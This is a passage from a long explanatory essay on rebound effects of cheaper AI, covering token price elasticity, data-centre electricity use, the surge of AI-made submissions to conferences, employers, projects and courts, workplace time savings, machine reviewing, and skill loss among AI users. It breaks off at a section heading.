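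Rebound also depends on whether the energy service becomes cheaper. If a machine becomes twice as efficient while the price of fuel doubles, its running cost stays the same, so nobody has a reason to use it more. Oman and colleagues describe a similar case in the United States, where coal was expensive during the First World War. Between 1915 and 1930, power stations cut their carbon emissions per unit of electricity by four fifths. Railways, steelworks and cement plants also became more efficient, and the country's coal consumption fell. Oil was replacing coal in some markets at the same time, so efficiency was probably only part of the reason.

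## Demand for AI computing as prices fall

Tokens cost far less than they did in 2023, and people use far more of them. Many commentators call this the Jevons paradox, but they apply the name to three different quantities. In Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied it to spending on language models, which had doubled since late 2025 even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Others apply it to the number of tokens used. Jevons himself wrote about a physical resource. For AI, that resource is mainly electricity, which is what concerns Luccioni and colleagues.

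### Tokens, money and electricity

Two simple formulas connect the three quantities:

spending = tokens × price per token

electricity = tokens × electricity per token

If the average price of a token halves and people use three times as many tokens, spending rises by half. The effect on electricity use depends on why the price fell.

| Why the average price halved | Tokens | Spending | Electricity |
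|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips and software need half the electricity per token | ×3 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |
| Sellers accept a lower profit | ×3 | ×1.5 | ×3 |
| Customers switch to small models that need a tenth of the electricity | ×3 | ×1.5 | ×0.3 |

Only the first row shows backfire in Jevons's sense. In the second row, electricity use triples although nothing became more efficient, and in the third it falls by 70% while spending rises. An elasticity above 1 means that spending rises when the price falls. We can conclude the same about electricity use only if the electricity per token falls in the same proportion as the price.

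### An elasticity just above one

The most careful estimate of the elasticity comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and estimated the elasticity from the OpenRouter data. A simple comparison of prices and use gave 0.55, but this is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more customers.

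To remove differences in quality, Demirer and colleagues looked at open-source models, which any company can download and run, so several companies often sell access to the same model at different prices. They measured how many more tokens a company sold when its price fell relative to its competitors' prices for that model on the same day. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

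This is also the elasticity for one seller of one model, and total demand responds less. For example, two companies might run the same model and each sell 100 million tokens a day. If one cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million, its elasticity is about 1.1. But if 8 million of the extra tokens went to customers who switched from the other company, total use rose by only 3 million, or 1.5%, while the average price fell by about 5%. The elasticity of total demand is then about 0.3.

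For this reason, Demirer and colleagues interpret a figure "just above one" as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They add that OpenRouter's software often chooses the seller for the customer, partly by price, so some of the measured response was automatic. In 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer mentions an elasticity.

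Their theory uses spending as a proxy for resources because it assumes competition keeps prices equal to costs. This may be roughly true of open-source models. But the developers of closed models, which outsiders cannot download, usually kept a model at its launch price for as long as they sold it. If their running costs fell, customers had no lower price to respond to.

Daily price changes also can't show how companies respond over several years. Demirer and colleagues accept that firms take time to decide how much to use AI, and that demand may respond much more in the long run. That response could plausibly be weak or strong. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) imagines a bank with $2 million approved for reviewing contracts with AI. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts, but its budget stays fixed at $2 million, which gives an elasticity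 of exactly 1.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues for a larger elasticity of demand. When tokens are cheap, a company may redesign its software so that an agent reasons for longer, keeps more text in memory and uses more tools. If a tenfold price cut leads the company to use thirty times as many tokens on each customer complaint, the elasticity is about 1.5 even if the number of complaints stays the same. This mechanism is realistic, but the paper's elasticity of 1.42 comes from simulated firms that follow the model's rules, not from purchases by real firms.

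### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

OpenRouter has since published much more dramatic numbers. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid use grew 44-fold, spending grew 7.6-fold and the average price of a token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity e would follow from

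44 = (1 ÷ 0.17)^e

which gives about 2.1. That would be strong evidence for the Jevons paradox, at least in money. But several other things changed during the year.

Agents, which can call a model hundreds of times for a single task, became more common. Customers that OpenRouter classes as agentic users accounted for 76% of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume*, 2026). Cheap tokens encourage people to use agents, but so do models that can finish longer jobs, and a model released in August was not available at any price in January. OpenRouter also gained customers. Its figures leave out subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI developers, so a company that switches from buying directly to buying through OpenRouter looks like new demand.

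The average price can also fall without any seller cutting a price. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month from a model that costs $10 per million, then starts a new project that uses 900 million tokens a month from a model that costs $1 per million. Its average price falls by 81%, from $10 to $1.90, while its use grows tenfold and its spending nearly doubles. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 1.4, even though neither model's price changed.

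Much of the fall in the average price on OpenRouter seems to come from customers choosing cheaper models, some of them new. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 421 paid models for 90 days from late August and found that 76% kept the same list price. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that about 80% of the tokens went through models costing less than $1 per million input tokens.

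The true elasticity determines how much of the 44-fold growth the lower price explains. The table treats the 83% fall as if it were an ordinary price cut.

| True elasticity | Growth caused by the lower price | Growth left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 26-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 18-fold |
| 1.1 | 7-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 2.1 | 41-fold | 1.1-fold |

At a price elasticity of 1.1, falling prices and all other causes contribute about equally to the 44-fold increase in demand, by factors of 7 and 6.3. If total demand is less elastic than that, as it should be in the short run, the other causes mattered more.

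OpenRouter's measure of the elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% while spending stayed flat, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026), which links to OpenRouter's post on whether the Jevons paradox is holding, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but the figure close to zero is the growth in spending.

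If price caused all the growth in use, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that a 10% price cut raises use by almost 80%. More likely, use was growing for other reasons while the average price hardly moved. If use grows by 30% and the price happens to fall by 5%, the ratio is about 5. Later in the year the price fell a lot, so the same background growth had less effect on the ratio. The ratio may therefore have dropped from 5.5 without customers becoming less sensitive to price. The recent figures are probably closer to the true response, but they still include growth that price did not cause.

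Other data give different estimates. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a panel of companies tracked by the finance platform Ramp, where token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. These figures imply an elasticity of 2.8 by the same crude method. They also imply that the average price fell by 58%, but Tunguz gives 43%, which would make the elasticity 4.3. The estimate is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends so heavily on how prices are averaged.

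### Two price curves

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen, while the price of using the best model available has risen. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its starting level in two years. Dubach cites MIT research in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold each year, and an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a task at fixed performance falls about 13-fold. In the same MIT research, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold each year, because they are larger and reason for longer.

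List prices for top models have risen as well. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 when it launched in July 2026, twice the price of Opus 5. The cost of a task depends just as much on the number of tokens used. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting needed 218 million output tokens to complete a standard set of benchmarks, at about $10 a task. At low effort it needed about a tenth as many tokens.

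A customer who wants the same job done each year can save nearly the whole cost as the price of that job falls, but customers who always buy the best model face rising prices. In 2025 the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant while the models they used became more capable, so on average they got better answers instead of lower prices. Token use also grew rapidly that year, and a lower average price can't explain the growth because the average price didn't fall.

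How much customers will pay for a more capable model differs greatly between tasks. In late 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation but only $0.17 for translation, where cheap models were already good enough. For simple tasks, people may be close to having as much quality as they want from AI, as they do with indoor lighting in rich countries, though they could still want a larger quantity, such as more translations.

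Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that reasoning models have no point at which more computing stops improving results, so developers and users will put any efficiency gain into longer reasoning, even if software becomes a thousand times more efficient. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it is most convincing for research mathematics or large programming projects, where a better answer can be worth almost any amount of computing. It fits badly with the 80% of OpenRouter's tokens that go through cheap models, because those customers could have bought more capable ones and chose not to.

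### Electricity in data centres

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours consumed worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030, to about 3% of world consumption, and use in AI-focused data centres to triple.

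The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total global demand grew by 3%. Data centres accounted for about 70 of the more than 800 terawatt-hours of global growth, or roughly 8%. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

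AI's own share is harder to establish. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) note in *The environmental impact of ICT* that estimates vary widely, partly because data centres run AI alongside other work and researchers define AI differently. The closest annual proxy is the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which rose by 50% in 2025, according to the same IEA research, reported by the trade publication Enlit.

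The IEA estimates that the electricity used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. However, more people are using AI, and they are giving it more demanding tasks, so a typical request today may not be the kind of task that last year's estimate covered. An agent that works on a program for an hour can use far more electricity than a chatbot that answers a question, even if both run on the most efficient chips available.

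Computing has grown quickly before while its electricity use stayed nearly flat. Wiesner and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's data centres did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Electricity per unit of computing therefore fell by 84%, and growth in use almost exactly offset that gain. AI is now growing faster than efficiency is improving, even though efficiency is improving faster than it did then.

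### Energy use outside data centres

AI also affects energy use in the offices, factories and lorries where people put it to work. In July 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimated this effect for the United States. They first worked out how much energy is used in work that AI could change, by matching the tasks in each occupation to the sector where people do them. They then calculated the change in each sector as

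change = exposed energy × [(1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1]

where η is the share of energy that AI saves per unit of output and ε is the growth in output that follows from lower costs. If AI saves 20%, energy use rises once output grows by more than 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

The results are in quads, a unit equal to about 293 terawatt-hours that is used for energy from fuels as well as electricity. They are based on the assumption that every sector fully adopts AI.

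| Sector | Exposed energy | Net change | 90% range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 4.2 | −0.22 | −0.50 to +0.08 |
| Industry | 4.5 | +1.25 | +0.49 to +2.19 |
| Commercial transport | 3.4 | +1.12 | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Total | 12.1 | +2.16 | +0.52 to +4.12 |

The total is more than three times the 0.6 quads of electricity that American data centres used in 2023. Offices save energy in this model because cheaper office work adds little demand for heated floor space, whereas people buy more goods and deliveries when prices fall. Most of the increase would be in industrial states. Texas would use 0.43 quads more, compared with 0.04 in New York.

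These are scenarios, and He and colleagues say that nobody has yet estimated AI's rebound in these sectors. They took their assumptions from older research, some of it on ride-hailing and self-driving cars, which may be a poor guide to freight. Whether energy use rises or falls in each sector also depends heavily on the multiplier they chose for how strongly demand responds to lower costs. Energy use rises when the multiplier is above roughly 0.8. They let it vary between 0.3 and 0.7 for commercial buildings and between 1.5 and 2.5 for industry and transport, so it is unsurprising that energy use rose in more than 99% of their simulations for the latter two. They note that this percentage is not the probability of an increase.

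The size of the total is also doubtful. A 50% rebound on a 20% efficiency gain means that output grows by 12.5%, which leaves half the saving. If one treats the 50% as the growth in output instead, the calculated energy use rises by a fifth, which would be backfire. When He and colleagues use the first, stricter method to convert rebound figures from the older studies, the total falls by half, to about 1.1 quads. Adoption in industry and transport is still below 1% by their measure, so most of this effect lies in the future if it happens at all. The study gives researchers good reason to measure energy use in factories and freight as AI spreads, but it doesn't show that AI has increased that use.

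### How much of the growth efficiency caused

The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the rebound for data centres. If electricity per task fell tenfold in 2025 and AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as many tasks, assuming the tasks were comparable and ignoring the electricity for training. Had the number of tasks stayed the same, the efficiency gain would have cut electricity use by 90%. Use instead rose by 50%, which is a rebound of 156% if efficiency caused all the growth.

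Efficiency gains almost certainly do not explain all of the growth in AI's electricity use. Suppose that they cut both the electricity and the whole cost of a task tenfold. This is a generous assumption, because chips and buildings make up most of the cost, so saving electricity alone would reduce it little. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the number of tasks would have grown 3.2-fold and electricity use would have fallen by 68%, a rebound of 24%. With an elasticity of 1.1, the number of tasks would have grown 12.6-fold and electricity use would have risen by 26%, a rebound of 129%. In the first case, efficiency held electricity use down while other causes pushed it up. In the second, efficiency accounts for most of the growth in tasks and about half of the rise in electricity use.

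Efficiency gains probably caused a substantial part of the growth in AI use, but the evidence is not good enough to give a useful estimate of the percentage, or even to determine whether AI would use more or less electricity without those gains. The price elasticity of demand seems more likely to be low in the short run, and experience with roads suggests that it is higher in the long run.

A shortage of computing power also affects the size of the rebound. In the summer of 2026 the heads of Alphabet and Amazon both said they could not meet demand. When every chip is busy, a more efficient model does not reduce electricity use, because the company gives the freed capacity to the next customer. The rebound is about 100% whatever the elasticity, and total electricity use depends on how fast companies can build. They are building quickly. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle invested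 $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach, and they have to commit much of that money before they know what demand or efficiency will be.

A better estimate would need price changes unrelated to everything else that affects demand. A temporary discount on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for OpenRouter customers in 2026 came close. In August, OpenRouter reported that average daily use was even higher after the discount ended than during it, mostly because of a few very large customers. The discount may have led them to build products that they then kept running, or their use might have grown anyway. A seller could find out by giving long discounts to randomly chosen customers and comparing their total AI use, including what they buy elsewhere, with that of customers who paid full price.

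## Institutions and workplaces facing more AI-made output

When AI makes text easier to write but reviewing it still takes a lot of effort, an institution that receives more text can spend less time on each item, find more reviewers or let people wait longer.

Imagine a grants office that has 40 hours of reviewing time a week and receives 40 applications, a quarter of which deserve approval. Reviewers spend an hour on each application and decide correctly 95% of the time. AI then makes applying easier, and the number of applications doubles. Suppose that with only half an hour for each, reviewers decide correctly 85% of the time.

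| | Applications a week | Time on each | Backlog after a year | Wrong decisions a week | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 min | 0 | 2 | 14% |
| Doubled, same care | 80 | 60 min | 2,080 | 2 | 14% |
| Doubled, half the time | 80 | 30 min | 0 | 12 | 35% |

If the office keeps spending an hour on each application, its decisions stay as good as before, but by the end of the year a new applicant has to wait another year for an answer. If it reads fast enough that nobody waits, it makes six times as many mistakes.

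The table assumes that the new applicants are as deserving as the old ones, but a count of applications can't show whether they are. If none of them deserved a grant, more than half of the hurried office's approvals would be wrong. If all of them did, because the old form had discouraged people with good claims, the office would approve about 42 deserving applicants a week instead of nine or ten, as long as it had the money.

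### What effort used to show

Effort limited the number of applications, and it also helped institutions choose between them. The economist Michael Spence explained how in 1973. Suppose a convincing application letter takes a suitable candidate one hour to write and an unsuitable candidate four, because they first have to find out what the work involves. If their time is worth $30 an hour and the chance of getting the job is worth $60, only suitable candidates will write one. The employer can then infer from a good letter alone that the sender is suitable. Once AI cuts the cost to a dollar for everyone, both kinds of candidate send good letters, and the employer can no longer use them to tell who is suitable.

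Effort was always a rough guide to quality. A polished letter may show only that the sender grew up speaking English or had time to spare. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) modelled what happens when applicants get access to AI, and found that evaluators may make either more or fewer mistakes. A decrease seems plausible where evaluators had relied on a signal that mostly measured something irrelevant to the job.

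### Scientific papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 papers in 2025 and again in 2026. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. Other computer science conferences have also grown, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* and, for the AI conference AAAI, Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

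| Conference | Field | Latest change | Growth in submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | Theory | 2026 to 2027 | 108% |
| SODA | Theory | 2026 to 2027 | 50% |
| ITCS | Theory | 2026 to 2027 | 66% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 2026 to 2027 | 200% |
| AAAI | AI | 2025 to 2026 | About 100% |

AI probably caused much of the growth in theory. STOC's numbers were flat for two years and then doubled, and it is hard to think of anything else that changed so suddenly. But nobody has counted the papers that would not exist without AI. The figures for ICLR and AAAI are harder to interpret because more people now do research on AI, whether or not they use it to write. STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose substantial use of AI, and the papers are public, so someone could at least count how many disclose it.

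Earlier models had a smaller measured effect. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review, from 2018 to mid-2024. They looked for each author's first abstract that seemed partly machine-written, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law).

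Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of the 36 to 60% increase. People who take up a new tool may already be on their way to writing more. The method also detects AI use only when an author posts a paper, so the apparent start of AI use is likely to fall in a productive period. Even if AI caused the whole increase and every author used it, that would not account for the doubling at STOC. Either the models of 2026 had a larger effect or something else contributed.

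Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 with the trends before ChatGPT. The number of papers was already rising. After 2022 it rose faster in computer science and physics, but in mathematics it grew only slightly outside Asia. Biomedical papers jumped in 2023, which they attribute mainly to recovery from the pandemic. They found little sign that papers had become worse or more alike, but they measured features such as vocabulary, structure and topic, which don't show whether a paper is correct. Their data also end before the surge in submissions for 2027.

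Researchers who write in a second language gained the most. Among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, AI use was associated with a 43% to 89% rise in output, depending on the server. For scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the range was 24% to 46%. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors who used AI cited more books, as well as newer and less well-known papers, so their reading may have broadened too.

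Reviewers meanwhile lost complex prose as a quick sign of a paper's quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would undo some of newcomers' gains.

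Some authors submit papers they can hardly have read. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with problems such as blank results or notes to replace invented figures with real measurements. Shah points out that the notes don't prove AI was involved, and 20 papers out of 60,000 is very few. Such papers are easy to reject, but a paper with plausible results that nobody measured would take a reviewer much longer.

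### STOC's new rules

STOC's committee worries that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. A correct paper of this kind might still make a useless talk, because the author could not answer questions. For 2027 the committee introduced five rules as an experiment:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
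- Authors have to give their names, where reviewers previously judged papers anonymously.
- The conference publishes every submission, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put papers into AI tools without breaching confidentiality.
- An author has to record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and have to disclose it.

The video requires authors to show that they understand their paper, and AI has not made understanding as easy to fake as writing. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would take almost 700 hours.

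Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, supports making it harder to generate papers from a few prompts but raises the concern that the video requirement will hurt non-native English speakers, who gained the most from AI writing tools. The limit of five papers could also hurt students whose adviser has already reached it.

The STOC committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the rules. With the rules in place, it received slightly more than 1,600. The load for each of the 99 committee members rose from about eight papers to seventeen, though they can ask outside experts for help. We can't tell how many submissions the rules prevented.

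AAAI recruited more reviewers instead. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people while submissions doubled to nearly 29,000, so there were fewer papers per member than the year before. Reviewing capacity can evidently grow quickly when enough people in a field are willing to review. But Verma notes that reviewers are almost always unpaid and that many are students or junior researchers. A committee that triples in a year probably has less experience on average. Online archives have less scope to add reviewers, and Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv has decided to cap how much each person can submit.

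### Job applications

LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen by 45% in a year. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) says that many people blame AI, but the figure doesn't separate AI's effect from those of a weak job market or easier application buttons. There is much stronger evidence that AI has made applications less informative.

The evidence on AI-written job applications comes mostly from Freelancer.com, where programmers and other freelancers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, according to Anaïs Galdin in the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how well each proposal addressed the particular job. Before AI writing tools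 became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. The score also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools became common, employers valued tailored proposals far less, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

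Cui and colleagues studied a writing tool that the site gave to subscribers on its more expensive plans in April 2023. Comparing workers with and without access, they found that using the tool made letters much more closely tailored to the job. After the tool was introduced, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so the link also weakened for letters written without it, and workers who still put in the effort got less credit for it.

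Weaker writers improved their letters most, but it is less clear whether they got more work. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, though this result did not hold up under every check. *Labor market signals* (2026), in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that AI helped weaker applicants write better letters but did not get them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Employers on Freelancer.com also began to rely more on workers' past ratings, and the link between ratings and replies grew 22% stronger. Newcomers have no ratings, so AI may have made it harder for them to get a first job, while making it easier to apply.

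To estimate the total damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and removed written proposals from it entirely. In the simulation, the main effect was on who got the jobs. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Even in this extreme case, where proposals carry no information, the combined gain to workers and employers from trading fell by only 1%, partly because employers paid less and workers no longer spent time writing. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages in the months after the tool's launch.

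### Bug reports and court filings

Security reports to curl rose from three or four a week to about ten a day during the burst of October 2026, and AI's role in this rise is clearer than in science or hiring. By Stenberg's account, people used AI for all the reports of the preceding months, though they would have found some of the flaws without it. AI let people build working demonstrations of flaws that they could not have built before, so curl can no longer treat a demonstration as good evidence that the sender understands the code.

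People who go to court without a lawyer have to write their own legal arguments, which is the part language models make easiest. The most systematic count so far covers only filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about these filings. He was finding about two decisions a week in early 2025, and two or three a day by that autumn. More than half of the filings came from people representing themselves.

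AI caused practically all of these errors, but the count is weak evidence of the total number of filings. Judges and opposing lawyers have become better at looking for invented cases, which would raise the count even if filings stayed the same. The database also excludes sound arguments written with AI. To measure AI's effect on volume, researchers would have to compare filings by people with and without lawyers over the same years, and allow for changes in legal fees and in the kinds of dispute that reach court.

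AI could considerably improve access to the courts, since many people with a good claim can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise give up. But lawyers tend to turn down hopeless cases, particularly if they are paid only when they win. When people file without a lawyer, the court and the other side have to read the weak claims that a lawyer might have turned down, and the other side may be paying its own lawyer by the hour.

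### Saved time inside firms

A company can decide how much its staff write and read, so it could turn faster writing into shorter days or more output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as teaching, journalism and software development, and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Their recorded hours and earnings did not change, and the data rule out average effects larger than 1%.

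AI also created new tasks for about 8% of the workers, including some who did not use it. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common, so the time savings are probably larger now.

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, describes eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company did not require employees to use AI, but those who did worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and often worked longer hours. Designers and product managers began to write code, which engineers then spent time reviewing and correcting. Employees also sent one last prompt before lunch or in the evening, and ran several AI tasks at once.

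This resembles what happened to curl, on a smaller scale and with the extra work coming from colleagues. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how common the pattern is or how much of the extra work came from AI rather than a busy year. Many employees enjoyed being able to do more. Ranganathan and Ye worry that the workload grew gradually without anyone deciding it should, and that tired people make worse decisions.

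Scientists report larger time savings. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI suggests ideas and analyses data faster than a laboratory can run experiments, so testing becomes the bottleneck.

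A backlog of untested hypotheses is much less worrying than a backlog of appeals, because nobody is waiting for an answer. It can even be useful, since a laboratory with 50 ideas can test the best five. But the laboratory has to identify those five before testing them, which becomes harder if AI makes every idea look well argued.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan examined a similar puzzle in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and gas stoves had not given American housewives more free time. In surveys compiled by the sociologist Joann Vanek, women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Cowan found that standards had risen, so families changed their clothes more often and expected more varied meals. The washing machine also replaced the laundress and the commercial laundry, so housewives took over work that other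 people had done for pay.

Like Cowan's housewives, Ranganathan and Ye's designers used a tool to do work that had belonged to a specialist. Hours alone don't capture the benefits of household appliances. Families in the 1960s were cleaner and better fed, and housework was less exhausting. Women spent less time on housework later in the century, when far more of them had paid jobs, so the long hours were not a permanent result of the machines. But appliances had been common for decades by then. Email may be another example of rebound. The writer Cal Newport argues that easier communication led people to expect quick replies, and that office workers now face an interruption every two minutes on average.

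### Can AI do the reviewing?

If the problem is that reading still takes a lot of effort, reducing that effort should solve it. AI can already find real faults in research. ICLR (2026) offered authors private feedback from a Google tool before they submitted their papers. When the machine learning conference ICML tried the tool, 35% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found a gap that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, but finding a gap that takes that long to fix is a fairly concrete result.

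There is less evidence about using AI in the review itself. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions, though reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7% longer. This is reassuring about limited help, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of using AI, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using a model anyway, which would have made the two groups more alike.

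Cheap reviewing may also have a rebound effect. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) proposes that when checking becomes cheap enough, organisations will check far more things, as long as they have a use for the results and other costs don't prevent it. Hill calls this the "Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation". Jev, named after Jevons, is TypeSafe AI's model that returns quick decisions and scores instead of text. A firm that checked a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or judge each proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. Hill offers this as a hypothesis to test and has no data showing that it happens.

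More checking can increase the work left for people. Suppose a firm's staff read 1,000 of its 10,000 expense claims each month. The firm then has a machine check all 10,000 and pass the doubtful ones to the staff. If the machine passes on 5%, the staff have 500 to read, half as many as before, but if it passes on 15%, they have 1,500. The firm may still be better off in the second case, because it catches problems it used to miss. For an institution whose intake has tripled, as ICLR's has, the machine would have to settle two thirds of the cases without human review to keep the human workload where it was.

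Letting machines settle cases alone is safer if several of them can check one another, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, judging whether one statement followed from another, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula for equally correlated judges gives

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

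where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation a hundred judges would be worth 2.2, and no number of them would reach 2.3. The correlation will differ for other tasks and models, but if it is anywhere near this high, buying more reviews from similar models soon stops helping.

Authors can also use the reviewer's tools. STOC is considering AI tools both for authors before submission and for reviewers afterwards. If both use similar models, authors will fix whatever the models can detect, and nearly every paper will pass the reviewers' AI check. The papers will be better, but the check will no longer help the committee choose between them, and the remaining faults will be the ones the models miss.

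Machine review works best on questions whose answers a machine can confirm, such as whether a program crashes or a proof is valid. Much of an institution's work can't be checked this way. Hill separates evaluation, which measures something against a criterion, from judging which criteria matter and from having the authority to act on the result. Even if a model confirmed that all 1,665 papers were correct, STOC's committee would still have to decide which results were important enough to present. A judge who receives an accurate summary of a 4,000-page filing still has to hear the other side and issue a decision that someone can appeal.

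## Human skill when AI does the work

Judges and reviewers who use AI need enough skill of their own to notice when it is wrong. Using AI may erode that skill or stop people from acquiring it.

### Lost skill, missing skill and misplaced trust

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, shows how these problems differ. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) on the doctor's screen. An experienced doctor who finds fewer polyps without the software than they did before they started using it has lost skill. A trainee who has always had the software on may never learn to search the bowel wall unaided. A doctor who notices something odd but moves on because the software did not mark it may be skilled but trust the software too much. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, call this last problem overreliance,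 meaning human decisions that follow a model's mistakes.

Lost skill, missing skill and overreliance need different tests and different remedies. Researchers can detect lost skill by comparing people's unaided work before and after they start using AI, and missing skill by comparing learners who had AI with learners who did not. To detect overreliance, they have to give people wrong advice and see who follows it. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice, but one who trusts the software too much might improve once told how often it misses polyps.

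### How ability can fall while every answer is right

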